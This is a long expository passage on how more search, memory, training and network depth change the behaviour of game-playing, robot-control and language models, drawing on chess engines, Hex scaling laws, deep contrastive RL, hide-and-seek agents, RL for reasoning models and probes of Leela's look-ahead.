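In chess, a computer 200 times faster lets a perfectly ordered alpha-beta search look about three half-moves further ahead. In Go, the same speedup adds only about two, because a typical position has about 250 legal moves and each extra half-move multiplies the work by the square root of 250, or about 16.

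Real chess engines gain more depth than this from extra work because they skip moves. In the Stockfish project's measurements, version 17 needed about 3,600 positions to reach depth 10 and 698,000 to reach depth 21, so roughly 200 times the work added 11 plies. These depths are nominal, and the engine leaves many branches unexplored. The three-ply rule applies only to a search that considers every move.

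Chess and Go differ far more in the total time a deep search takes than the comparison of three plies with two suggests. At Deep Blue's speed of 100 million positions a second, an ideally ordered search to 12 plies takes about seven seconds in chess ($30^6$ positions) and four weeks in Go ($250^6$ positions).

The positions a search reached would also be harder to score in Go than in chess. In chess, counting the pieces gives a crude but useful score, so a search deep enough to find the capture of a piece provides definite information. Go stones are all alike, and players win mainly by surrounding territory. Whether a group of stones will survive may depend on moves far beyond any feasible search. Programmers never found a quick scoring rule for Go as dependable as counting pieces is in chess, so alpha-beta search reached positions that it couldn't judge.

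Monte Carlo search, which Go programmers adopted from about 2006, doesn't need such a rule. It plays random moves from a position to the end of the game, where the score is easy to count, and repeats this many times. The estimated chance of winning has a standard error of about 5 percentage points after 100 random games and about half a point after 10,000. The estimate is biased because random players are bad at Go, and more games don't correct that. But the program also builds a tree of the most promising moves, so sensible moves gradually replace random ones near the start of each simulated game. With more computing power, the program can play more random games and build a larger tree.

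Neural networks then made the search more selective. If a network's policy narrows 250 legal moves to five plausible ones, each further half-move multiplies the work by five, even without alpha-beta's shortcut. The faster computer can then search 3.3 half-moves deeper, compared with less than one if it tried every move. The network's value estimate also replaces the random games and provides a much better evaluation of the position at the end of each line.

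According to a reader's comment under Christiano's post, the open-source Go program KataGo held a rank of 5 dan on an online server while using a single processor core and simulating only one line per move. Older programs could not reach that level even on large computing clusters. The report is informal, but it suggests that the older programs lacked more than speed. Faster hardware helped Go programs mainly indirectly, by making it practical to train neural networks.

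### When deeper search makes play worse

Around 1980, the computer scientist Dana Nau proved that in some games a deeper minimax search makes decisions worse, an effect he called *pathology*.

Suppose that every position offers two moves and that an evaluation function mistakes won positions for lost ones, or the reverse, 10 percent of the time. In a lost position, both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. A program that looks one half-move ahead recognises the loss only if it judges both of them correctly, and the chance of that is $0.9 \times 0.9$, or 81 percent. Its error rate for lost positions has gone from 10 percent to 19. For won positions the error rate falls to about 7 percent, but the next half-move reverses the roles. If won and lost positions are scattered through the tree at random, and the player to move is winning in 62 percent of positions at every level,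 the overall error rate grows:

| Half-moves searched | Positions misjudged |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 6 | 25% |
| 8 | 32% |

Chess engines escape this because the positions that can follow a move tend to favor the same player. A player who is a rook ahead after one move is usually a rook ahead after most of the others. Deeper searches also reach checkmates and captures, which can be evaluated with little doubt. In Heinz's matches, the version that searched deeper came out ahead at every depth tested.

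A milder form of the problem may still affect engines. Alsakka ran alpha-beta and Monte Carlo search on the same network. Searching one half-move ahead seemed to lower alpha-beta's rating by 34 points. That is within the test's margin of error, but it makes sense because a search that short can include the program's own capture and not the recapture. Alpha-beta gained strongly at depths 4 and 6, then stalled near a rating of 2,550, while Monte Carlo search passed 2,700. Alsakka's explanation is that alpha-beta amplifies the network's errors, while Monte Carlo search smooths them out by averaging, as Silver and colleagues had argued for AlphaZero. How much further search helps therefore depends on the game's structure, the evaluation function's errors and how the search combines scores.

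### Memory

Memory lets an engine store results from its search, but adding memory stops helping much sooner than adding speed does. In the Stockfish project's tests with games of about four minutes a side, reducing the transposition table, which holds these results, from 256 MB to 64 MB made no measurable difference. Reducing it to 1 MB lowered the engine's rating by 95 Elo points. In games of about one minute a side, reducing the table from 64 MB to 1 MB lowered the rating by 48 points. Memory that the search can't fill has no benefit, and longer searches produce more results worth keeping, so the Stockfish documentation recommends 16 MB for ten-second games and 192 MB for three-minute games.

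Engines can also use storage for *endgame tablebases*, which record the result of every position with a small number of pieces, assuming best play. To build one, programmers list the positions, mark the checkmates, and work backward to find the results of the rest. An engine with the table can then look up the answer without searching. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* reports that building the seven-piece tables involved a machine with 384 processing threads and more than a terabyte of memory. With these tables, a program never misses a win or a draw once only seven pieces remain. In these endgames, engines have reached the limit of their design, as the noughts-and-crosses program did.

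The storage needed grows very fast with each added piece. According to dangi12012, in *8man Endgame Tablebases ELO gain?*, the tables take up 939 MB for five pieces, 149 GB for six and 16.7 TB for seven, and the eight-piece set might need 1,700 TB.

Although tablebases are perfect, they barely affect results. The six-piece tables gained Stockfish about 15 Elo points in versions 6 to 11. The gain fell to 7 in version 12, when the developers introduced neural evaluation, and to less than 3 in version 15. For version 17.1, Uski's *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test* found a gain of 1.26 points, with an uncertainty of 1.46, over 50,000 games. Apparently the newer versions evaluate positions well enough to handle most of these endings without the tables, which take up an enormous amount of memory.

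### How the engines do on the three tests

A smooth rating curve doesn't show whether extra search produces new behaviour. An engine finds a particular combination suddenly, when its search first reaches the payoff. But payoffs lie at many different depths, and a rating averages over thousands of positions, so many small jumps would look like a smooth curve. The steady changes of move in Crafty and DarkThought are consistent with this. Extra search therefore passes the test of new behaviour when it brings the payoff of a sacrifice or other manoeuvre within reach, as with Deep Blue's pawn offer in 1996.

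There is less evidence that style changes generally at some particular search budget. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025) is relevant because it examines the character of play instead of its strength. It used games that Stockfish played against itself at a range of depths, from about the level of top human players upward. Comparing Stockfish with itself shows the effect of search better than comparing it with people, since an engine and a person differ in far more than depth. Showing that more search produces a new kind of competence would require finding a type of play that is absent below some depth and common above it, and that isn't just a tactic that takes more moves to succeed.

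None of the engines passes the test of new mechanism. Fritz ran the same procedure at depth 12 as at depth 5, and Braun's network had the same weights at 100 searches as at 100,000. Looking up an answer in a tablebase is a different process from searching for it, but programmers built the tables and wrote the lookup code. Programmers also made the change from alpha-beta to Monte Carlo search in Go.

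The experimenters recorded only the results of chess games, so the rating experiments could not have detected a new kind of competence. They didn't need to look for one, however, because Rebel can output only chess moves, no matter how much it searches.

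## More training: when new behaviours appear

Unlike extra search, extra training changes the network itself, so it seems more likely to produce a new kind of competence. If a network acquired one suddenly, its performance should jump at some amount of training or some network size instead of rising steadily.

### Board games without sudden insights

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, looked for such jumps in Hex. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-type networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers with 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of them during training and had the snapshots play about 700 million games against one another. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards of this size, so Jones could tell how far each network was from perfect play.

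Jones found no spikes in the ratings, which might have meant that a network had found some key insight. In each training run, the rating started at the level of random play, rose and then flattened out. The best results for each amount of computation followed the same S-shaped curve on every board, except that perfect play took about seven times as much computation for each step up in board size.

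On the rising part of the curve, a network with twice as much training computation as its opponent won about two thirds of the games, which corresponds to a lead of about 120 Elo points. The fitted slope is a little steeper, at 500 points for ten times the computation, or about 150 points per doubling. Jones compares the two-thirds figure to a toy game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two thirds of the time. If Hex worked like this, a stronger network would have a larger pool of strategies to pick from, which is a difference in quantity rather than kind. Jones says the match may be a coincidence.

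Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar regularity in Connect Four and Pentago. In Pentago, players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. A Connect Four player has at most seven moves to choose from and a Pentago player up to 288, yet the results were almost identical. If two fully trained Connect Four networks have $N_1$ and $N_2$ weights, the first one's expected score is

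$$E = \frac{1}{1 + (N_2/N_1)^{0.88}}$$

For Pentago the exponent is 0.87, so a network twice the size of its opponent should score about 65 percent. For training computation the exponent is 0.55 in both games, so doubling the computation gains about 66 Elo points, less than half as much as in Hex. Neumann and Gros don't know why, but suggest that the type of game may matter, or that Jones varied the number of layers while they varied only the width. In Connect Four the trend continued until the networks came within about ten points of a perfect player.

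Some of this smoothness comes from measuring with Elo. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, extended Elo to two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They ran every agent on the same levels and compared agents in pairs, giving a win on each level to the one with the higher score. The agents gained 241 Elo points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in training computation, and the trend allowed good predictions for much larger training runs. The average score was far less predictable. One reason is that game designers decide how many points each achievement earns. An agent that discovers a valuable new source of points may double its average score, but it gets only one win for each level on which it beats a rival. So, as with search, agents may still learn distinct skills one at a time even when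 the Elo curve is smooth.

Zheng and colleagues also found that in Craftax, at the smaller budgets, the best network size did not always grow with the amount of computation. They connect this to *ray interference*, in which progress on one part of a task holds back learning of the others, and they doubt that every environment has a scaling law.

### When larger networks play worse

Adding resources can make a network worse. In their later paper, Neumann and Gros trained networks on checkers and on Oware, a game in which players capture seeds from a row of pits. Larger networks played better up to a certain size, beyond which they played worse. Oware networks trained with different settings became stronger than these, so the first group had not peaked at perfect play.

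The cause seems to be how the games end. In Connect Four, pieces fill the board, so the number of possible positions keeps growing. In Oware and checkers, players remove pieces until little is left, and many games pass through the same few endings, which therefore appear often in the training data. The larger Oware networks learned these endings very well but judged openings less accurately than smaller networks did. The largest network got better at judging openings at first, then got worse as training continued.

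This was a bad trade, since even an unguided search can handle most of those endings, while openings require judgement. Neumann and Gros suggest that the network kept its knowledge of endings because the correct values of these positions hardly change during training, whereas the value of an opening position keeps shifting as the players improve. They admit the explanation is incomplete. The pattern is harder to see in checkers, and removing late positions from the Oware training data didn't solve the problem.

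### A humanoid that learns to walk and climb

Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, found the kind of jumps Jones had looked for. They trained simulated robots (an arm that moves objects, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid) to reach targets. Networks for such tasks usually have two to five layers. Wang and colleagues tried 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 layers on ten tasks, and went up to 1,024 on a task where a wall separates the humanoid from its target.

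Their method, *contrastive reinforcement learning*, uses no human demonstrations and no hand-designed rewards for things like good posture. It trains two parts together. The *actor* chooses the robot's movements, and the *critic* judges how well a movement serves a particular goal. The critic learns from recordings of the robot's own attempts:

1. The training procedure picks a state $s$ and an action $a$ from a recording, along with a state $g$ that the robot reached later in the same attempt.
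2. It mixes $g$ with states $g_j$ from other attempts.
3. The critic has to pick out the state that really followed. Its weights change so as to reduce

$$-\log\frac{e^{f(s,a,g)}}{\sum_j e^{f(s,a,g_j)}}$$

Here $f$ is the critic's score for how well an action fits a goal. The actor learns to choose actions that score highly for the given goal. Even failed attempts are useful, because the robot always ends up somewhere, and the critic can learn how it got there.

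Wang and colleagues measured how many of the 1,000 time steps in each attempt the robot spent near its target:

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm pushes an object, easy version | 308 | 762 |
| Ant in the hardest maze | 215 | 387 |
| Ant in a big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid on open ground | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid with a wall in the way | 3 | 159 |

In several tasks, performance barely changed as the researchers added layers, then jumped at what they call the *critical depth*. This was 8 layers for the ant in the big maze and 64 for the humanoid with the wall.

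The robots' behaviour also changed. On open ground, the humanoid with four-layer networks fell over or threw itself toward the target. With 16 layers, it walked there upright. In the task with the wall, a humanoid with 64 layers struggled to get around the obstacle and collapsed. With 256 layers, it sometimes folded forward and vaulted over the wall, or sat on top and wriggled across. Performance continued to improve up to 1,024 layers in the critic. The actor had only 512 because training became unstable with more.

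This is stronger evidence of new behaviour than anything from the chess engines. Walking and climbing over a wall are recognisable types of behaviour that the shallow networks didn't show, whereas a chess engine's new combination is another sequence of captures and checks. However, Wang and colleagues identified the behaviours by watching the robots, and didn't report how often each one occurred. They also doubled the depth at each step, so walking may develop gradually between 8 and 16 layers.

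There is also some evidence of a new mechanism. In one maze, the ant has to start by moving away from its target. The four-layer critic seemed to score positions by their straight-line distance from the target, even when a wall was in the way, while the 64-layer critic's scores followed the shape of the maze. This is a single example, but it suggests the deeper network had learned something about routes that the shallow one had not.

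To test whether the networks could combine what they had learned, Wang and colleagues trained an ant only on targets up to three units away, then gave it targets up to six units away. With four layers, the ant reached only the easiest of the new targets, while with 64 it sometimes reached the hardest. This is a limited kind of new competence, because the body, the maze and the type of task all stayed the same.

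### Why adding layers was not enough

Adding layers helps only if the network's design can use them. Wang and colleagues used three existing techniques to keep the training of very deep networks stable. *Residual connections* are shortcuts that carry a signal past a group of layers, *layer normalisation* keeps the signals at a similar scale, and the *Swish* function determines each neuron's response. Replacing Swish with the more common ReLU function greatly reduced the benefit of depth, and removing the normalisation made performance significantly worse. Simply adding 60 layers to an older network would probably not have produced a walking humanoid.

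The learning rule mattered even more. Wang and colleagues gave extra layers to three standard methods that learn by repeatedly updating their estimates of future reward. None improved beyond four layers, and some got worse. Two methods that learn by imitating successful attempts made no useful progress on the humanoid or in the ant's big maze at any depth, although one improved with depth on the easy arm task.

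In the two humanoid maze tasks, the standard method SAC, with a network of ordinary size, did about as well as the 64-layer contrastive networks and learned faster at first. This weakens the case for depth, because a different learning rule could replace much of the depth in these tasks.

Making the network wider had much less effect than making it deeper. On all three tasks where Wang and colleagues compared the two, a network with 8 layers of 256 neurons outperformed one with 4 layers of 2,048. The wide network has about 35 million weights, while even a 32-layer network with 256 neurons per layer has only about 2 million, so the new behaviour can't be due to the number of weights alone. Depth gives a network more steps in sequence, and extra layers also helped far more than extra width in the theoretical results on transformers.

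Wang and colleagues then separated a network's ability to learn from the quality of its experience. One robot, the "collector", explored and recorded everything it did. Two other networks, one deep and one shallow, learned only from these recordings:

| Collector | Deep learner | Shallow learner |
|---|---|---|
| Deep | Does well | Does much worse |
| Shallow | Does badly | Does badly |

The deep learner could not make up for a shallow collector's poor exploration, and the shallow learner fell behind even with good recordings. The jumps therefore require both a network that can represent the skill and attempts close enough to the skill to teach it. The two can reinforce each other, since a robot that stays on its feet longer will also see more of the maze.

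Extra depth helped little when Wang and colleagues trained on fixed datasets instead of letting the robot explore. Performance dropped sharply between 4 and 64 layers in two of three such tests and improved only slightly in the third. More layers led to new behaviour mainly when the robot could collect better data by exploring.

### Doing the same with fewer layers

Three studies from 2026 changed other parts of the design and found that the critical depth for a task is not fixed. *ANCRe* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) changed only the shortcuts. In Wang and colleagues' networks, each shortcut skips one group of four layers. Zhang and colleagues connected each group to all the earlier ones and set the strength of each connection through training, which adds only a handful of adjustable numbers. With this change, a 16-layer network matched or beat an ordinary 64-layer one on four of the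 robot tasks. Many of the extra layers in the original networks had apparently been compensating for an inefficient arrangement of shortcuts.

In *Three Steps at a Time*, Korniak, Dybek and colleagues (2026) had the actor choose three movements at once and the critic judge all three together. On the ant's hardest maze, a 2-layer network of this kind did as well as a 16-layer network that chose one movement at a time. Across 11 tasks in which the robot gathered its own data, its success rate nearly doubled on average. They think a short sequence of movements gives the critic more information about where the robot is heading than a single movement does. On the humanoid task, their method did at least as well as the original at every depth, and deeper networks still helped.

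In *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026) replaced the contrastive objective with one that trains the critic to estimate how soon the robot will reach its target. With 32 layers, this method beat 64-layer contrastive networks on 7 of 12 tasks. When they made the ant's big maze four times larger, the new method's success rate stayed above 80 percent, while the contrastive method's fell below 30 percent. On the easy arm task, the new method was nearly perfect with four layers, while the contrastive method needed 16 for comparable results.

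Adding depth did not get the humanoid to stay at the target until the objective required it. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues first rewarded the humanoid only for reaching the target quickly. As the number of layers rose from 4 to 32, the share of attempts in which it touched the target rose from under 40 percent to 100 percent. But it lunged at full speed and fell over, so it spent almost no time at the target at any depth. When they changed the objective to require staying at the target for 32 consecutive time steps, the humanoid slowed down as it approached and kept its balance, and deeper networks did this better.

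This result fits the third view particularly well. More layers made the humanoid better at whatever the objective rewarded, but they produced a stable stance only once the objective favoured staying upright.

### Hide-and-seek

A network of fixed size can also develop new behaviour if it trains for long enough in a rich environment. The best-known example is an experiment by the AI company OpenAI, described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). Teams of one to three "hiders" and one to three "seekers" played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, boxes and ramps. The agents could move objects and lock them in place. At the start of each game, the hiders had some time to prepare while the seekers could not move. Hiders received a reward when no seeker could see any of them, and seekers received the opposite. Neither team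 received a reward specifically for using tools.

Over hundreds of millions of games, the two teams went through a sequence of strategies:

| Team | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Seekers | Chase the hiders |
| Hiders | Move boxes together to build a shelter |
| Seekers | Push a ramp against the shelter and climb over the wall |
| Hiders | Lock the ramps away before building |
| Seekers | Climb onto a box and "surf" on it to the shelter |
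| Hiders | Lock every box and ramp in advance |

The surfing surprised the researchers. It works because the simulation lets an agent move while gripping a box, even when it is standing on that box, so the seekers can ride the box across the room.

In the standard setup, the network had about 1.6 million weights and needed 132 million games, or 34 hours on OpenAI's computers, to learn to lock away the ramps. Batch size, the amount of experience used for each update of the weights, also mattered. Agents trained with large batches reached this stage, but those trained with an eighth or a quarter of the standard batch size never did. In this case, the amount of a resource determined whether a new kind of behaviour appeared.

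Each new strategy also changed the other team's task. Once the hiders built shelters, the seekers benefited from learning to use ramps, and the hiders then benefited from locking the ramps away. The learning rule and the reward stayed the same, but the problem kept getting harder. Self-play in chess works similarly, since a stronger opponent punishes smaller mistakes. However, the hide-and-seek world contained movable objects, so competition could lead to building and climbing. In a world without boxes, the agents could have played just as many games and not learned to build anything.

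Baker and colleagues also tested whether the agents could use their skills elsewhere. They trained them further on five new tasks in the same simulated world, such as counting objects, returning to a starting point and moving boxes to marked places. For comparison, they trained some agents from scratch and others that had already learned to explore through a kind of artificial curiosity. The hide-and-seek agents did better than both groups on three of the five tasks, though only modestly. They could build a shelter when playing hide-and-seek, but even with further training they were not much good at using the same skill for a different goal.

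### Language models that practise mathematics and code

The same question has led to a dispute about language models. Since about 2024, AI companies have improved their models' mathematics and programming with *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*. The model writes several attempts at a problem, and a program checks the final answers or runs the code. Training then makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The trained models score much higher than the *base models* they started from. This could mean that they have learned to solve new problems, or only that they have become more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally.

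Researchers try to tell these apart by giving the base model many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts looks incapable in a single test, but it has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If the base model catches up with the trained one when both get many attempts, training may have added reliability without adding new solutions.

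Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared several models before and after reinforcement training on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did clearly better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

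An example with two problems and made-up numbers shows how a model can get better and worse at once:

| Model | Attempts | Solves problem A | Solves problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 30% | 2% | 16% |
| Trained | 1 | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| Base | 256 | 100% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| Trained | 256 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Training made the model concentrate on an approach that works for problem A, and it stopped trying the rare approach that solves problem B. Yue and colleagues also found that the base models already assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. In their view, reinforcement training had mostly made the models better at finding solutions that the base models could already produce. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's written solutions could solve problems that its base model could not.

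The test is weaker when the answers are short, because a model can guess them. In the American AIME competition, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have about a 64 percent chance of finding the right one in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found that many contained valid reasoning. Programming problems are harder to solve by luck, because the code has to pass a set of tests.

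A deeper problem is that the test is informative only for numbers of attempts that someone could actually run. A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts, even a poor base model would eventually write any proof. This is the limit argument again, and it is little guide to what a model can do in practice. If training raises the chance of a solution from one in a trillion to one in two, it seems reasonable to say that the model has gained an ability.

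Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL*, a study from Nvidia. They suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and used too few kinds of problem. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. To keep the model from settling on one approach too early, they penalised it for moving too far from a reference copy of itself, which they updated periodically. The trained model often solved certain logic puzzles that the starting model had failed in every attempt.

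The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics problems that the starting model already handled well, *ProRL* found little or no improvement when the model was given many attempts at each problem, as Yue and colleagues had. So the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. *ProRL*'s starting model had also already learned from the written solutions of a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, so it may have had useful skills that it couldn't yet combine. And a model can fail a puzzle every time only because it gives its answer in the wrong format, in which case learning the format would look like a new ability.

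Artificial tasks avoid some of these problems because researchers can control what the model already knows. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented a set of operations on strings of letters and taught a model to perform each one separately. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to apply two operations in a row. It could then handle longer chains than any it had practised. Practising only single operations did not have this effect. The model did seem to learn a new skill, combining operations, but only after it had learned each operation and was rewarded for combining them.

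*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) offers similar evidence. Its experiments used small models trained from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so the researchers knew exactly what the models had seen before. Reinforcement learning extended what the models could solve in 128 attempts when the practice problems were slightly too hard for them, but not when the problems were already easy or far too hard.

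These results had narrowed the dispute by 2026 but not settled it. Few researchers would now expect a single answer for every model and task, since the result depends on what the base model knows, how hard the problems are and how long training lasts. Zheng and colleagues still described the scaling of reinforcement learning as poorly understood, and noted that studies of language models tend to track specific quantities, such as the pass rate on one dataset. Outsiders usually can't run the comparison on the largest commercial models, because they lack access to the base model and to a list of its training data.

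## Whether stronger networks work differently inside

To apply the test of new mechanism to a network, researchers have to examine its *activations*, the numbers its layers compute between input and output. AlphaZero's chess network produces 16,384 of them after each of its 20 main blocks, and none is labeled with its meaning.

### Probes and interventions

A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to read a fact about the position from the activations. To find out whether a layer represents being in check, they run many positions through the network, record the layer's activations $\mathbf{z}$, and look for weights $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $b$ that make

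$$\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z} + b$$

high when the king is in check and low when it isn't. The chess network itself stays the same. If the formula also works on new positions, the layer contains the information in a form that is easy to read.

The board already determines whether a king is in check, so a layer can only rearrange that information so that a simple formula can extract it. Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful probe could compute the answer without the network's help. They also train probes on the bare board, or on a network with random weights, to see how much the trained network contributes.

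However, an accurate probe doesn't prove that the network uses the information the probe detects. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, warn that a probe may also pick up something correlated with the concept. For instance, a probe for king safety might actually be detecting the number of pieces left on the board.

To find out what a network uses, researchers have to interfere with it. A common method is *activation patching*:

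1. Run the network on a position and record the probability it gives to the best move.
2. Change a detail of the position, such as one pawn, so that this move no longer works, and run the network again.
3. Run the original position once more, but replace the activations in one place with those from the changed position.
4. If the probability of the best move drops, the network needed the information in that place.

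In *ablation*, researchers set an activation to zero instead of replacing it. Patching and ablation both give evidence about causes, but they don't reveal what an activation represents. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, notes that patching can miss effects spread over several components. An intervention can also put the network in a state that no real position would produce, and the output is then weak evidence of how the network normally works.

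### When chess concepts appear in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero for a million steps and probed every layer for chess concepts at many points during training. They took some concepts, such as king safety and mobility, from the handwritten evaluation function of Stockfish 8, and added 116 of their own, including forks and pins. AlphaZero had learned only from self-play, but the probes used positions from human games, so the test was the same for every version of the network.

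Many concepts started to become readable around 32,000 steps, about 3 percent of the way through training. AlphaZero's choice of opening moves also changed quickly during this period. Stockfish's overall score for a position was hard to read before 16,000 steps, and the probes stopped improving at about 128,000. A second training run gave very similar results.

McGrath and colleagues also predicted the network's value estimate from the concepts. Early in training, the estimate depended mainly on material (the pieces each side has), while king safety and mobility mattered only later. Another probe detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, and it was more accurate in later layers. They concluded that the network itself looks at least one move ahead, instead of leaving this entirely to the tree search. This is close to a change from counting pieces to working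 out moves, which would count as a new mechanism, but the evidence comes only from probes.

### Several moves ahead in a single pass

Stronger evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Its network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights that treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines this network without its tree search. With a single pass per move, the network still has a rating of over 2,600 on the website Lichess.

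The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved but a smaller, weaker Leela network did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. A network that chose the knight move by the move's general appearance would have little reason to use the information on h4. If the network looks ahead, patching the activations on h4 should make it less likely to play the knight move.

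In most of these puzzles, the square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. About two thirds of the way through the network, patching it divided the odds of the correct first move by about 6.5 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. No other square had an average effect nearly as large, except the altered square and the first move's destination. Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that often carried information from the second move's destination back to the first move's. In more than 10 percent of the puzzles, setting one of the network's 1.5 million attention values to zero was enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent.

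A probe could also predict the landing square of the player's second move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe on a network with random weights. The trained network therefore contains information about the future move, and the interventions show that it uses that information.

Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle, whereas a search compares several. Cruz extended this work with 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves about equal probability. Interfering with a later square in one line often made the network favour the other, as one would expect if it was comparing both. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh half-move, although the probe was much less accurate that far ahead.

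These effects varied with the type of puzzle, and different attention heads mattered when the line ended in checkmate. Cruz leaves open whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns. Either way, the network has only 15 layers in which to look ahead, and Cruz thinks seven half-moves is near its limit.

### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

A network that computes the right answer may still play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after a given layer, by sending that layer's activations to the output stage without any contribution from the later layers. They then had the resulting players compete:

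| Point at which they read the move | Elo |
|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 351 |
| After layer 6 | 993 |
| After layer 12 | 1,117 |
| After layer 13 | 1,356 |
| After layer 14 | 1,670 |
| After layer 15, the whole network | 2,268 |

The last three layers add more than 1,100 rating points. However, training never required the earlier layers to produce a move, so their low ratings don't show how well a shorter network would play.

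In 8,648 difficult puzzles, a middle layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. The interventions from Jenner's study gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was working. About 87 percent of the solutions involved a sacrifice, but the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions.

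To test this, they worked out which change in the activations would make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, and applied it just before the last layer. The network then solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 it had missed and miss 129 it had solved.

It can be hard to tell whether a stronger network has a new mechanism. A weak network may already look ahead but rarely act on the result, and a stronger one might differ only in how much the look-ahead affects its final choice. Someone who saw only the networks' choices could mistake this for a new ability to calculate.

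### Plans in Sokoban

Leela's training gave it examples of good search to imitate. Programs that play Sokoban show whether planning can develop without such examples. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

*An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) introduced a network with no built-in planning procedure for games like this. It is a stack of modules with memory, and the stack runs several times before each action. The network can learn to plan only through ordinary reinforcement learning.

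*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network forms a plan from which the researchers could predict its actions about 50 steps ahead. Interventions confirmed that the plan influences those actions. The plan becomes longer and more accurate over the first few steps of a level. The network sometimes walks in circles at the start, which gives it time to compute before it has to push a box, and the researchers found that training rewards this behavior.

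The network plays better when it processes the starting position several times before its first action, with its weights unchanged. This benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps of training, then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network was learning to solve the medium ones without the extra processing. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues also link the appearance of internal plans during training to the ability to use extra computation.

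Extra time helps because the memory carries the unfinished plan from one step to the next. AlphaZero's network has no such memory, so running it twice on the same position would give the same answer.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the procedure. The network keeps something like a set of maps of the warehouse, including maps for the different directions in which a box can be pushed. On these, a high value at a square means that a box there will go in that map's direction. The network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals, and puts negative values at obstacles. The evidence from chess is less specific, and nobody has precisely described how Leela's look-ahead works. The Sokoban findings also make it harder to dismiss that network's planning as a collection of memorised responses.

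### Chess without search

A network can also learn from search results without searching during a game. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. A single copy of Stockfish would have taken about 24 years to produce the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. They trained transformers to predict these estimates. To choose a move, the network scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score.

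The largest network, with 270 million weights, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in blitz (fast chess) against humans on Lichess. Memorization can't explain this, because almost every game soon reaches positions that weren't in the training data. Its rating against other programs was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely than humans do, or that the ratings of the two groups of opponents may not be comparable.

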